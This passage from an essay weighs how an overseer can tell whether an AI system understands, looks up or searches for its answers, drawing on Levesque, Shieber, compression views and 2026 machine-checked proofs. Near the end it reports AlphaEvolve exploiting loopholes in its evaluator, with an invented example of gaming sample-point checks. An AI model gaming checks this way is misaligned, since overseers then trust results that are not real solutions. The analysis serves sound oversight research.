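The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a different test in the essay *Truly Part of You* (2007). He was criticizing AI programs that stored facts as links between suggestively named symbols, which meant little to the program and could not be recovered once they were gone. He advises readers to ask whether they could regenerate something they think they know if it were deleted from their mind. For example, a person who forgot every proof of Pythagoras's theorem would pass if they could prove it again. The test becomes stricter as more is deleted, so a person who also forgot the theorem would have to notice that there was something to prove.

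Requiring a system to rediscover a result before crediting it with understanding is too strict, because most mathematicians understand theorems that they could never have discovered. But rediscovery is strong evidence against lookup, since a system that had only stored the answer couldn't recover it once the entry was gone. Developers could test a machine for this by keeping a result out of its training data, although they would also have to remove every paraphrase and every consequence that gives the result away.

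Search can also pass the test. A program given the side lengths of a few right-angled triangles, such as 3, 4, 5 and 5, 12, 13, can try short formulas until one fits them all, and it will soon reach a² + b² = c². It has then regenerated the theorem without understanding why it holds, and it would also accept a false formula that fit the same triangles. Asking for a proof is a better test, but a program can search for proofs too.

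### Levesque's Summation Room

Block's conversation machine is the main objection to the ability view, since it can converse for an hour from stored replies and apparently understands nothing. One response is to work out how big such a machine would have to be. The AI researcher Hector Levesque does this for a simpler task than conversation in his 2009 paper *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* He imagines a person who can't add sitting in a room. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back the sum of each list.

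In one version the person uses Book A, which lists the answer to every possible question. It has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections for the second number, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the right place and copies out the sum. Levesque agrees that this person isn't adding. But the book needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. The usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is about 10⁸⁰, so each atom would have to store 10¹²⁰ sums. (Levesque allows 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, which hardly helps.)

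Shortcuts don't make the book feasible. The order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum, so one entry could serve for every ordering of the same list, but the book would still need more than 10¹⁸¹ entries, and this shortcut relies on a fact about addition. A book with only 10²⁰ entries would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

Book B is a pamphlet with a ten-by-ten table for adding single digits and instructions for working through the twenty numbers column by column from the right, writing down the last digit of each total and carrying the rest. Following the instructions gives the right answer for all 10²⁰⁰ lists. Levesque claims that someone who memorizes the pamphlet has learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition and don't know what the symbols stand for.

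Book B also contains a table, so Book A isn't a fake just because it uses one. Levesque imagines a Book C, which comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, about 10²⁰ entries. The person adds the list by using the device repeatedly. Levesque counts this as real addition, done in base ten billion instead of base ten. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, one use of the device would be enough, and he would call that lookup. Unlike Book A, which contains nothing anyone could extend, Books B and C break a problem into parts and combine the results, so a page of extra instructions would let them handle longer lists.

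Levesque concludes that a person who reliably gives the right sums must be using a method, and that any such method deserves to be called addition. Conversing in Chinese is far more complicated than adding twenty numbers, so he thinks it absurd that Searle could do it with a book that taught him no Chinese.

The Summation Room shows that behaviour can rule out lookup, but not that a system understands whenever it uses some other method. A pocket calculator uses a method, but few people would say that it understands arithmetic. It can't explain why carrying works, as Hills would require, or say what would change if people counted in eights.

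### Shieber's statistical argument

Unlike conversation, Levesque's task has a right answer for every question. Stuart Shieber admits that Block's machine is logically possible, and that passing a Turing test therefore can't logically prove intelligence. But he argues that passing can still provide a slightly weaker kind of proof, which computer scientists call an interactive proof.

Suppose Peter claims that two large networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots would turn one into the other. Victoria can't check this herself, so she secretly picks one of the networks at random, scrambles its labels and asks Peter which one it was. He can always work it out if the networks differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, and will be right half the time. His chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would then be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.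 Victoria can make her remaining doubt as small as she likes by adding rounds, though she never gets a proof in the ordinary sense.

A series of Turing tests can work in a similar way. Suppose a system has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of remarks. The judge draws k sequences at random and passes the system if it responds sensibly to more than three-quarters of them. The probability that a system without the capacity passes is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. A modest sample therefore supports a conclusion about conversations that nobody has held.

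Block's machine has the capacity, so sampling alone doesn't expose it. But it must store an entry for every possible conversation, and the number of entries grows exponentially with conversation length. English carries about one bit of information per character, or five per word, because much of each sentence is predictable from what came before. At 200 words a minute, that is nearly 17 bits per second, so each extra second of talk multiplies the number of entries by about 100,000. If the judge talked for Block's full hour, the machine would need roughly 10^18,000 entries.

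In 2007 Shieber put the storage capacity of the universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, which he considered a great overestimate. That would let a memorizing machine handle a conversation of about 140 words, or less than a minute. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, then lowered the limit by taking communication into account. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a larger machine can store more but takes longer to fetch a reply. The best compromise is a ball of storage about 13.5 light-seconds in radius, roughly ten times the distance to the Moon. Even with one bit in every cube 10⁻³⁵ metres across, this machine could pass a test of at most about 27 seconds.

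A stricter limit from gravitational physics depends on a region's surface area instead of its volume, and it reduces the result to 18 seconds. A machine one mile in radius that stored a terabit in each cubic centimetre would last 5.6 seconds. The result is not very sensitive to the estimates, because making the machine a hundred thousand times bigger adds only a few seconds. Anyone who has talked with a chatbot for a few minutes on subjects of their own choosing therefore has very good evidence that it isn't Block's machine.

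Block can accept all of this, since his machine only has to be logically possible. Shieber asks what a test can reveal in a universe like this one, and he says that some other argument against the Turing test may succeed. His question is more useful to an overseer, who will never meet a physically impossible machine.

### Foreseen questions

Both arguments assume that the questions come from a huge space and that nobody knew in advance which ones would come up. If the examiner in the Summation Room used the same hundred lists every time, someone who knew this could pass with a hundred entries. Public benchmarks are much closer to this than to a free conversation. GPQA, a well-known benchmark of graduate-level science, has 448 multiple-choice questions. Each has four options, so the correct letters would fit into 112 bytes, less than a text message can hold. Physical limits on storage therefore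 don't rule out passing such a test by looking up the answers.

Shieber calls this problem the "cooked demo". If a judge keeps to topics that a program handles well, the transcript looks just as impressive as one from an honest test. An interactive proof convinces only the person who chose the questions, because nobody else can be sure that the questions were random and secret. An overseer who reads a company's published test results is in the same position as someone reading the transcript.

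A test can be weaker evidence of understanding when a system's designers knew the type of question in advance, even if they hadn't seen the questions themselves. *The flawed Turing test*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the hypothetical example of an AI built to track rats across a city that unexpectedly passes a Turing test. This would be strong evidence of intelligence because nobody designed the AI to pass. The same result would be weaker evidence if the system had been built for the test. Similarly, a student who has practised only last year's exam may do well this year but know little else.

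Secret questions don't fully solve this. The small model that answered X-ray questions without the X-rays had never seen the test questions, but it had learned cues that ran through the whole benchmark. Levesque and Shieber show that pure memorization is impossible for a large enough range of questions, but shortcuts take little storage. Levesque grants that simple tricks can work in restricted conversations. For example, a program that types only "I love the Yankees!" may be a fair imitation of a fanatical baseball fan. In *On Our Best Behaviour* (2014), he adds that AI researchers should study intelligent behaviour itself rather than "a good semblance" of it. An overseer who wants to test for intelligent behaviour itself has to vary the questions so that the cues no longer work, which requires some idea of what the cues might be.

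### Search needs very little storage

The arguments also don't rule out competence that comes from search. Block had considered requiring that an intelligent system avoid an "exponential explosion of search". Shieber (2006) points out in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?* that the explosion in Block's machine is in its size, not in the time it takes to find a reply. He therefore replaced Block's condition with a limit on storage. This limit rules out Block's machine, but a system can use less storage by computing for longer.

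Suppose the task is to find the smallest factor, other than 1, of a twenty-digit number. A table of the answers would need about 10²⁰ entries. A program of a few lines can instead divide the number by 2, 3, 4 and so on until one divides it exactly. It can stop at the number's square root, so it needs at most ten billion divisions, which take about ten seconds at a billion per second. The program is always right, needs almost no memory, and works on new numbers. It also meets Levesque's demand for a method that extends to longer inputs, although every two extra digits make the worst case ten times slower. Yet the only knowledge of numbers built into it is what a factor is and when to stop looking. An examiner who wanted a test that this program would fail would have to limit computing time as well as storage.

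Conversation is harder to handle by search. A program could generate millions of possible replies, but it would need a checker to pick out the sensible ones, and a checker that could do this for any remark would already have much of the ability in question. Factoring suits search because a single division shows whether a candidate is right. Answers to many problems in mathematics and programming are similarly easy to check, so in those subjects a correct answer to a new and difficult question is good evidence that the system didn't look it up, but much weaker evidence that the system understands.

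## The view that understanding is compression

Levesque's pamphlet of adding rules and his book with an entry for every possible list give exactly the same sums. The obvious difference is length, since the pamphlet runs to a few pages and the book wouldn't fit in the universe. Some philosophers and computer scientists think this difference is close to what understanding is. On their view, a person who understands a subject has a short description from which they can work out a great deal about it. If that is right, an overseer could measure understanding by the length of that description in bits.

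### Theories as short programs

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin defends the slogan "comprehension is compression". In *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity* (Chaitin, 2002), he treats a scientific theory as a computer program whose output is the observations. The complexity of the observations is the size of the smallest program that produces them. He traces the idea to Leibniz, who wrote in 1686 that whatever follows an extremely complex rule passes for irregular. If a law can be as complicated as we like, some law will fit any set of observations, because it could just list them, so finding a law is an achievement only if the law is shorter than the list.

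Statisticians have a precise version of this, called minimum description length. Write L for length in bits. A hypothesis H compresses data D when

L(H) + L(D given H) < L(D).

On the left-hand side, L(H) is the length of the description of the hypothesis, and L(D given H) is the length of the description of whatever the hypothesis gets wrong or leaves open. The right-hand side is the length of the data listed outright.

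Suppose experimenters measure 1,000 falls in a vacuum and record each distance in 20 bits, enough to distinguish about a million distances. The times are already known, so the data to describe are the distances, and listing them takes 20,000 bits. Now suppose the formula for falling objects takes 200 bits to write as a program, and its predictions are so close that each measured distance can be recovered exactly by choosing one of eight small corrections, which takes 3 bits. The formula and the corrections take 200 + 3,000 = 3,200 bits, less than a sixth of the list.

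The saving depends on how much data there is. Ten falls take 200 bits to list but 230 bits with the formula, which gives a shorter description only from the twelfth fall on. The rule also disfavors hypotheses that overfit. A curve with 1,000 adjustable numbers could pass through every measurement and need no corrections, but stating those numbers would take about as many bits as LOOK-UP's table, which just lists the measurements.

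### Dennett's bar codes

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett approached the question of whether beliefs are real by asking when any pattern is real. He printed frames of 900 dots in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so that each frame looks like a bar code, and then added random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. The sender can instead transmit the rule and a list of exceptions. Naming one dot out of 900 takes about ten bits, so a frame with a few exceptions needs far fewer than 900 bits. The noisiest frame has so many exceptions that this method saves no bits.

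Dennett concludes that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if no one can find that description. He requires the description to belong to a general system. Naming the six frames A to F and sending a single letter therefore does not count, because a system that can name every possible frame needs names 900 bits long.

Two people can find different real patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones uses a simple rule that is often wrong, while Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise and uses a more complicated rule that is wrong less often. If both bet on the next dot and allow for their own error rates, both can get rich. Engineers make Jones's choice when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's. Dennett also points out that Brown has to do much more calculation for each prediction, which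 the bit count doesn't include.

### Rebuilding a proof

Dennett's patterns are in the data whether or not anyone notices them. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) requires the short description to be in someone's mind. On his account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. They also need a process for unpacking the representation and some sense of which information is relevant.

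Wilkenfeld's main example is a fellow graduate student who memorized a complete proof that a certain system of logic is sound, meaning that it never leads from truths to a falsehood. The student wanted to write the proof as fast as possible in an exam, but he would have been lost if he had forgotten even a trivial step. An experienced logician remembers the strategy of the proof and the rules of the system, and rebuilds the rest in slightly different words each time. Students who have just crammed may be able to recite more facts about logic than their teacher, but Wilkenfeld thinks understanding logic consists in the teacher's ability to rebuild a large amount of it from the little she remembers.

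One critic suggested that useful knowledge would explain such cases as well as compression does. Wilkenfeld replies that someone who can construct whole new proofs from what they remember understands more than someone who can derive only one new consequence. Anyone who agrees is already comparing how much a person stores with how much they can produce, which is a measure of compression.

A harder problem is that some compression seems irrelevant to understanding. A computer could shorten a proof by exploiting patterns in which symbols often occur next to each other, but these patterns have nothing to do with why the proof works. Wilkenfeld answers that people could hardly rebuild a proof from that kind of compression, and that his account is about people. This answer doesn't help with AI, because a machine can use any regularity it finds. Anyone who applies the account to machines has to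 specify which regularities count toward understanding.

### Freeborn's four conditions

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, tries to do this for neural networks. He treats compression as necessary for understanding but not sufficient. A system understands some property of a target, such as the shape of an orbit, insofar as it meets four conditions:

1. Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
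2. The model tracks the property without memorizing it.
3. Stable "bridge principles" connect the model to the target. In a neural network, these include the fixed steps that turn measurements into inputs and output numbers into predictions.
4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

One of Freeborn's worked cases uses a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The formula (2 − √(x² + y²))² + z² − 0.7² gives every point in space a number, which is zero on the surface, negative in the dough and positive everywhere else. Freeborn trained a small network to predict this number from a point's three coordinates, using 262,144 points. The training data contained no mention of holes. When he plotted the points where the network's output was zero, he got a single closed surface with exactly one hole. He concludes that the network has some understanding of the doughnut's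 overall shape, although it has no concept of a hole.

The hole alone doesn't establish this, because a table of the same 262,144 numbers, plotted the same way, would also give a surface with one hole. The network differs from the table in that it compresses the values. It has only 4,481 adjustable numbers, about one for every 58 training values, so it can't have stored each value separately. The formula compresses them much further, with just two adjustable numbers, the radii 2 and 0.7. It also makes what-if questions easier to answer. Raising the 0.7 makes the doughnut fatter, whereas the network builds its surface from many flat pieces and probably has no single number for thickness.

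Freeborn is not quite consistent about his fourth condition. He mostly counts the program that extracts the surface and finds the hole as part of the system, but in a note he calls the extraction step a tool of the human investigator. If the extraction step is only a tool, the network never derives anything about holes.

Measuring compression is also harder than it looks in the doughnut example. At seven bits per entry, the complete table of sums modulo 113 takes about 89,000 bits. Freeborn trained his own network on these sums, and it too learned the rule. But it has roughly 400,000 weights, so even at one bit per weight it is longer than the table. The relevant length is that of the shortest program that does what the network does, which is presumably much shorter. But mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest program for a given output. An overseer can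 therefore show that a system's behaviour has a short description by finding one, but can't conclude from a failed search that none exists.

### Fractured understanding

The patchwork of flat pieces illustrates what Freeborn calls the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. He thinks deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, often produces real understanding, but in fragments. The variables inside a network seldom match the natural variables of the subject. Each fragment may work only for a certain range of inputs, so a small change that moves an input out of that range can change the answer abruptly. Some fragments depend on patterns that hold only in the training data. Others mix several factors, which makes it hard to reuse one without the rest.

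Freeborn gives three reasons to expect this. A large network can fit its data in many ways, and most of them are patchworks. Training improves the network in small steps, so it tends to reach a workable patchwork before a unified rule. Once the patchwork makes few errors, training creates little pressure to reorganize it. The network that learned sums modulo 113 was an exception partly because its training penalized large weights, which favours simpler solutions.

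If Freeborn is right, an overseer can learn less from each test. He borrows the word "monstrous" from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis for a theory whose parts lend each other no support. A correct prediction for a two-second fall is some evidence about the prediction for a nine-second fall if one formula covers both, but not if separate fragments handle short and long falls. Two systems with the same test score could therefore deserve different amounts of trust outside the tested range, even if both compress their data.

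### Shortcuts compress too

Freeborn requires more than compression because a shortcut can pass the description-length rule. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. Recording who is ill takes one bit per patient, or 1,000 bits. The hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that leaves a mark on the film, and the rule "ill if the mark is present" is right for 95% of patients. Stating this rule might take 100 bits, and an efficient code can record the exceptions in about 0.29 bits per patient, so the total is about 390 bits instead of 1,000.

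Suppose a rule based on what pneumonia does to the lungs is right for 98% of patients but takes 5,000 bits to state. Listing the exceptions adds only 0.14 bits per patient, but the total is about 5,140 bits, five times as many as the plain list takes. The description-length rule therefore selects the rule based on the mark on the film.

More data of the same kind may eventually reverse this. After about 34,000 patients, the medical rule's greater accuracy makes up for its length. But if the mark were right for 98% of patients too, the shortcut would still compress the data better, however many patients the hospital added. Data from a second hospital, where the mark is unrelated to illness, would be far more useful. There the shortcut's code, which is designed for rare exceptions, would need more than two bits per patient and do worse than the plain list.

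Wilkenfeld faces a similar difficulty with a small set of points scattered around a simple curve. He accepts that an elaborate curve fitted to those points could give more understanding of them, taken alone, than the simple curve with a list of errors. The simple curve gives more understanding of the points' place in the wider world, because it predicts new points better. So which curve gives more understanding depends on which data one asks the system to compress. An overseer cares about the cases in which people will use the system, most of which haven't happened yet.

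Freeborn's test for memorization helps here. The tester changes features that should make no difference, such as the lighting in a photograph or the machine that took an X-ray, and checks that the predictions stay about the same. A model that relies on the mark on the film fails this test. But the tester again needs some idea of the cues in advance, and people who rely on AI because they don't understand the subject may not have one.

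### Blind search is short

Brute-force search programs are a different kind of counterexample. Trial division, which factors a number by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on, takes only a few lines of code, or perhaps 500 bits. A table of the smallest factor of every 100-digit number would take about 10¹⁰² bits. The program is a far shorter description of the same information, and unlike a shortcut, it is right about every number.

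But for a 100-digit number it may need 10⁵⁰ divisions. At a billion divisions per second, that would take 10⁴¹ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. So a program with almost no knowledge of numbers gets an excellent score, although no one could use it on a number of that size unless one of the factors is small.

Other searches have the same form. A program can generate every string of symbols in order of length, pass each one to a proof checker and stop when the checker accepts a proof of the desired theorem. The program might take a few hundred lines, most of them for the checker. Given unlimited time, it would prove every theorem that follows from its axioms. If short descriptions with rich consequences were enough for understanding, this program would understand nearly all of mathematics.

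*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) scores a system by dividing the logarithm of the number of independent outputs it can produce by the length of its description. A system *memorizes* if its description grows with the number of outputs, and *knows* a subject if its description stays fixed while the outputs increase without limit. The definition handles Block's conversation machine well, giving it a score close to zero. But an electronic circuit that adds numbers of a fixed width doesn't know addition by this definition, because wider numbers need more circuitry. Trial division does count as knowing how to factor, since the same few lines of code work for numbers of any size. The definition therefore ranks a program that can take longer than the lifetime of a star to factor a large number above a circuit that adds correctly in a billionth of a second.

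Chaitin deliberately leaves out running time. He argues that the laws of physics can be simple even if working out their consequences takes very long, and he cares more about the complexity of the ideas than the effort of applying them. That is reasonable if the question is whether the universe is comprehensible. An overseer, however, is judging a system that has to answer within seconds or days. Because description length ignores running time, it can detect a system that relies on lookup but not one that relies on search.

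### Counting the steps

Dennett gives running time more weight. He discusses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one short rule about their neighbours. A large enough pattern of cells can work as a computer and play chess. An observer could predict its next move exactly by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who recognizes the chess player can instead work out a likely move in their head by considering what a good move would be. This prediction is riskier, but Dennett thinks the large reduction in computation easily justifies some errors.

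Computer scientists have several ways to include time in the measure itself. Leonid Levin's is to add the logarithm of the number of steps to the length of the program:

cost = length in bits + log₂(number of steps).

Levin's measure uses the logarithm of running time because it reflects the work of finding a program by trying them all. One more bit of length doubles the number of programs to try, and doubling the running time also doubles the work, so each adds one bit to the measure.

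Levin's formula penalizes running time too lightly to expose blind search. It adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the program's length in bits, and a lower total is better. Trial division on a 100-digit number can take about 10⁵⁰ steps, whose logarithm is about 166, so a 500-bit program scores 500 + 166 = 666. The quadratic sieve is a much faster method that uses the fact that a difference of two squares splits into factors. For example, 8,051 is 90² − 7², so it equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. A program for the sieve might be 24,000 bits long and factor a 100-digit number in about 10¹³ steps, which an ordinary computer can do in hours. Its score is 24,000 + 43 = 24,043, about 36 times worse than that of trial division, which would never finish in practice.

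The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure, called logical depth, that separates a program's running time from its length. An object's depth is roughly the time a near-shortest program needs to produce it. A random string is shallow because its shortest program just prints it, and a string that repeats 01 is shallow too. A table of the Moon's positions for the next century is deeper. It contains little more information than the equations and starting positions behind it, but it saves its owner the work of calculating. But depth is a property of the table, not of its user. A person who looks up the Moon's position benefits from the calculation without needing to understand it. The same would be true of LOOK-UP if someone filled its table by running EQUATION.

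Scott Aaronson, in his essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), suggests that philosophers pay attention to how quickly the number of steps in a computation grows with the size of the problem. He asks what it means to know a prime number. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2^43,112,609 − 1, which has almost 13 million digits. The short phrase "the first prime larger than that" also picks out exactly one number, and a simple search would eventually find it. Yet nobody would say that mathematicians knew that prime. Aaronson's explanation is that they had a fast method for writing out the digits of the first number, but no method guaranteed to be comparably fast for the second.

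The simplest way for an overseer to apply this is to set a hard time limit. Suppose the limit allows 10¹⁵ divisions, which take about 12 days at a billion per second. Trial division can then factor any number of up to 30 digits, but it can factor a longer one only if that number happens to have a small factor. A computer a thousand times faster would add only six digits. The sieve handles 100-digit numbers well within the limit, but it also fails on long enough numbers. The limit therefore measures how long a number each method can factor, and it doesn't neatly separate programs that understand from those that don't.

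An overseer has to combine a time limit with a limit on length, because otherwise a developer could run a slow search in advance, store the results and pass the timed test by lookup. The two limits together still won't expose a shortcut like the rule about the mark on the film, which is short and quick to apply. To expose that kind of shortcut, the overseer also has to test under changed conditions.

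Within those limits, the three ways of getting a right answer differ in program length and speed. Lookup is long and fast, blind search is short and slow, and a good model is short and fast. Take the greatest common divisor of two 100-digit numbers, the largest number that divides both. A table would need about 10²⁰⁰ entries. A blind search that counts down from the smaller number might need almost 10¹⁰⁰ steps. Euclid's method divides the larger number by the smaller, replaces the larger with the remainder and repeats until nothing is left over. For 1,071 and 462, the remainders are 147, 21 and 0, so the answer is 21. For two 100-digit numbers, it never needs more than 500 divisions. The program is about as short as the blind search, but it uses a fact about how numbers depend on each other, namely that any number that divides both also divides the remainder.

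## The view that reliability matters and understanding does not

An overseer can check that 21 is the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 without knowing whether the program used Euclid's method, looked the answer up in a huge table or counted down through the candidates. The number 21 divides both, and any number that divides both must also divide 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071, which equals 21, so no common divisor is larger. Someone who only wants the right number has no reason to ask whether the program understands division.

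The fourth view takes this attitude to AI in general. Its defenders can accept that some systems understand more than others. They claim that an overseer's decision depends on how likely an output is to be right in the conditions of use, and that an overseer who knows that likelihood gains nothing from knowing whether the system understands.

### Competence without comprehension

The view's best-known slogan, "competence without comprehension", comes from Dennett. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he compares a termite mound with a church by Antoni Gaudí. The two look similar, but Gaudí had plans and reasons, while no termite has any idea what the colony is building. Natural selection likewise produced eyes without any grasp of optics, and computers do arithmetic without knowing what a number is. Dennett thinks that comprehension, where it exists, is made up of many smaller competences.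 He worries, however, that people will overestimate how much their new tools comprehend and give them authority beyond their competence.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, makes a related argument from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that researchers keep trying to build human knowledge of a subject into their programs, and that general methods that use more computing power keep outperforming these programs. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to use human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go two decades later. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computing power grows. But his advice is for people who build systems, and it doesn't address whether a system that learns ends up understanding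 its subject or when anyone should trust the result.

People already trust many instruments that understand nothing. Aspirin is a better example than the usual one, a thermometer, because a critic can reply that the thermometer's makers understand it. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and the pharmacologist John Vane explained how it relieves pain only in 1971. For the seventy years in between, doctors relied on its record. Around 1980, researchers used case records to link aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Doctors had known the drug's main mechanism for about a decade by then, but that knowledge hadn't revealed the danger.

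Juan Durán and Nico Formanek turned this attitude into a theory of justification in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They were writing about computer simulations with so many steps that no person could follow them all. Their position, computational reliabilism, holds that a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives right results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can support a claim of reliability:

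- tests that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- agreement between different models of the same thing;
- the history of successes and failures with similar methods;
- the judgment of experts.

None of these requires the simulation to understand anything, or the user to follow its steps. Durán and Karin Jongsma later applied the theory to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). They argue that reliability can justify a doctor's belief in a system's result, but that acting on the result raises ethical questions that reliability alone doesn't answer.

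### A counterexample anyone can check

The clearest case for this view is in mathematics, where a reader can sometimes check a result completely. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is about maps that take a few numbers and return just as many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map can be reversed near a given point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another map of the same kind reverses the entire map, so no two points go to the same place.

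In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three dimensions for which this is false. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). One of its three formulas, 2x − 3x²y − x³z, gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 at the second of those points and also gives 0 at the other two. The remaining formulas take a few more lines to check. The determinant takes longer to check by hand but is routine for a computer. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the map with the proof software Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

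The mathematician Terence Tao discussed the map two days later in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new. Tao says that verifying the map is extremely quick, but thinks a brute-force search is highly unlikely to find such a map. Its determinant could have 1,330 coefficients, all but one of which must vanish, while each of the three formulas has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

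That makes blind search unlikely, but it doesn't show what Claude did instead. Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 and credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with suggesting the problem. Van den Essen, who had worked on the problem since 1985, wrote in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was "not at all clear" how Alpöge had found the example. Van den Essen then showed how a person could have found it. He began with the formula x + x²y + x³z, which factors as x(1 + xy + x²z). No formula in a reversible map can factor like this, so any map containing it that met Keller's condition would refute the conjecture. He took the simplest option at nearly every later choice and reached essentially the same map after a few pages of algebra. But a former student's remark about Alpöge's map had pointed him toward that first formula, so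 his route shows how easy the search looks in hindsight.

### A proof that nobody had read

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a smooth estimate of how many prime numbers lie below a given number. For a trillion, the estimate exceeds the true count of about 37.6 billion by 38,263. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a trillion is a million.

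Alpöge released a proof, also found with Claude, on November 20, 2026. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge thought of combining two quite different ideas from a simpler "toy" setting and guided the work to a similar situation in the real problem. After that, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". At one point the argument needed a long chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude astonished Alpöge by suggesting a chain √X steps long for a sum of length X. The timeline of advances runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a result that Alpöge lists as the first step, to November 16. This sounds more like guided work than blind search, but it is one participant's description, and it doesn't establish how many attempts failed or what led Claude to √X.

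As Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports, Alpöge published no conventional paper. The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that spells out mathematical arguments so completely that a computer can check every step. A fairly small program called the kernel does the checking. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.)

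Part of their work was checking the statement, since the kernel would also accept a flawless proof of the wrong theorem. They used two separate tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran another check on university computers and found that the results rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and six kernels accepted it.

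A sound kernel accepts a proof only if the theorem follows from the axioms. So if the kernel is sound and accepts Claude's proof, the theorem follows, however the proof was found. Claude might have understood the zeta function deeply or tried a trillion variations. Even if the 17 million lines had come about by a cosmic accident, like the one Block imagined for his conversation machine, the Riemann hypothesis would be just as well established. The method still matters to anyone who wants to predict whether Claude will solve the next problem, but a bad prediction wastes computing time without making anyone believe a false theorem.

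### What a search does to a flawed checker

The argument depends on the checker being sound. If the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, the overseer also needs to know how many candidates the system submitted. For example, say a checker accepts every right answer and one in a million wrong ones. If an expert submits ten candidates, one of them right, the chance that any wrong one passes is about 1 in 100,000, so the overseer can rely on whatever passes. If a search program submits ten million candidates, one of them right, about ten wrong answers also pass, and a candidate that passes has only about a 1 in 11 chance of being right.

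Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that a search runs into the checker's mistakes only by chance. A search that uses the checker's scores to choose its next candidates will move toward mistakes that score well. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, which was applied to 67 mathematical problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for further changes. Sometimes the system found loopholes in the evaluator instead of real solutions. This happened, for example, when the evaluator tested a condition only at sample points although it had to hold everywhere, or when it relied on the answers of a cheap and unreliable language model.

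An invented example shows how testing only at sample points can go wrong. Suppose the task is to find a function that never drops below zero and has the lowest possible average between 0 and 1. The best possible average is zero. But if the evaluator tests the function only at multiples of 0.01, it will accept −sin²(100πx), which is zero at those points and negative everywhere between them, with an average of −0.5. Multiplying the function by a thousand improves the score to −500, and a longer search will improve it further. Anyone who looked at a graph of the function would immediately see that it drops below zero between the test points.

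Lean's kernel has had flaws too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, that the kernel accepted because of a bug. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that an out-of-date copy of a second, independent checker also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug. The developers had a fix for the kernel an hour after they received the bug report.

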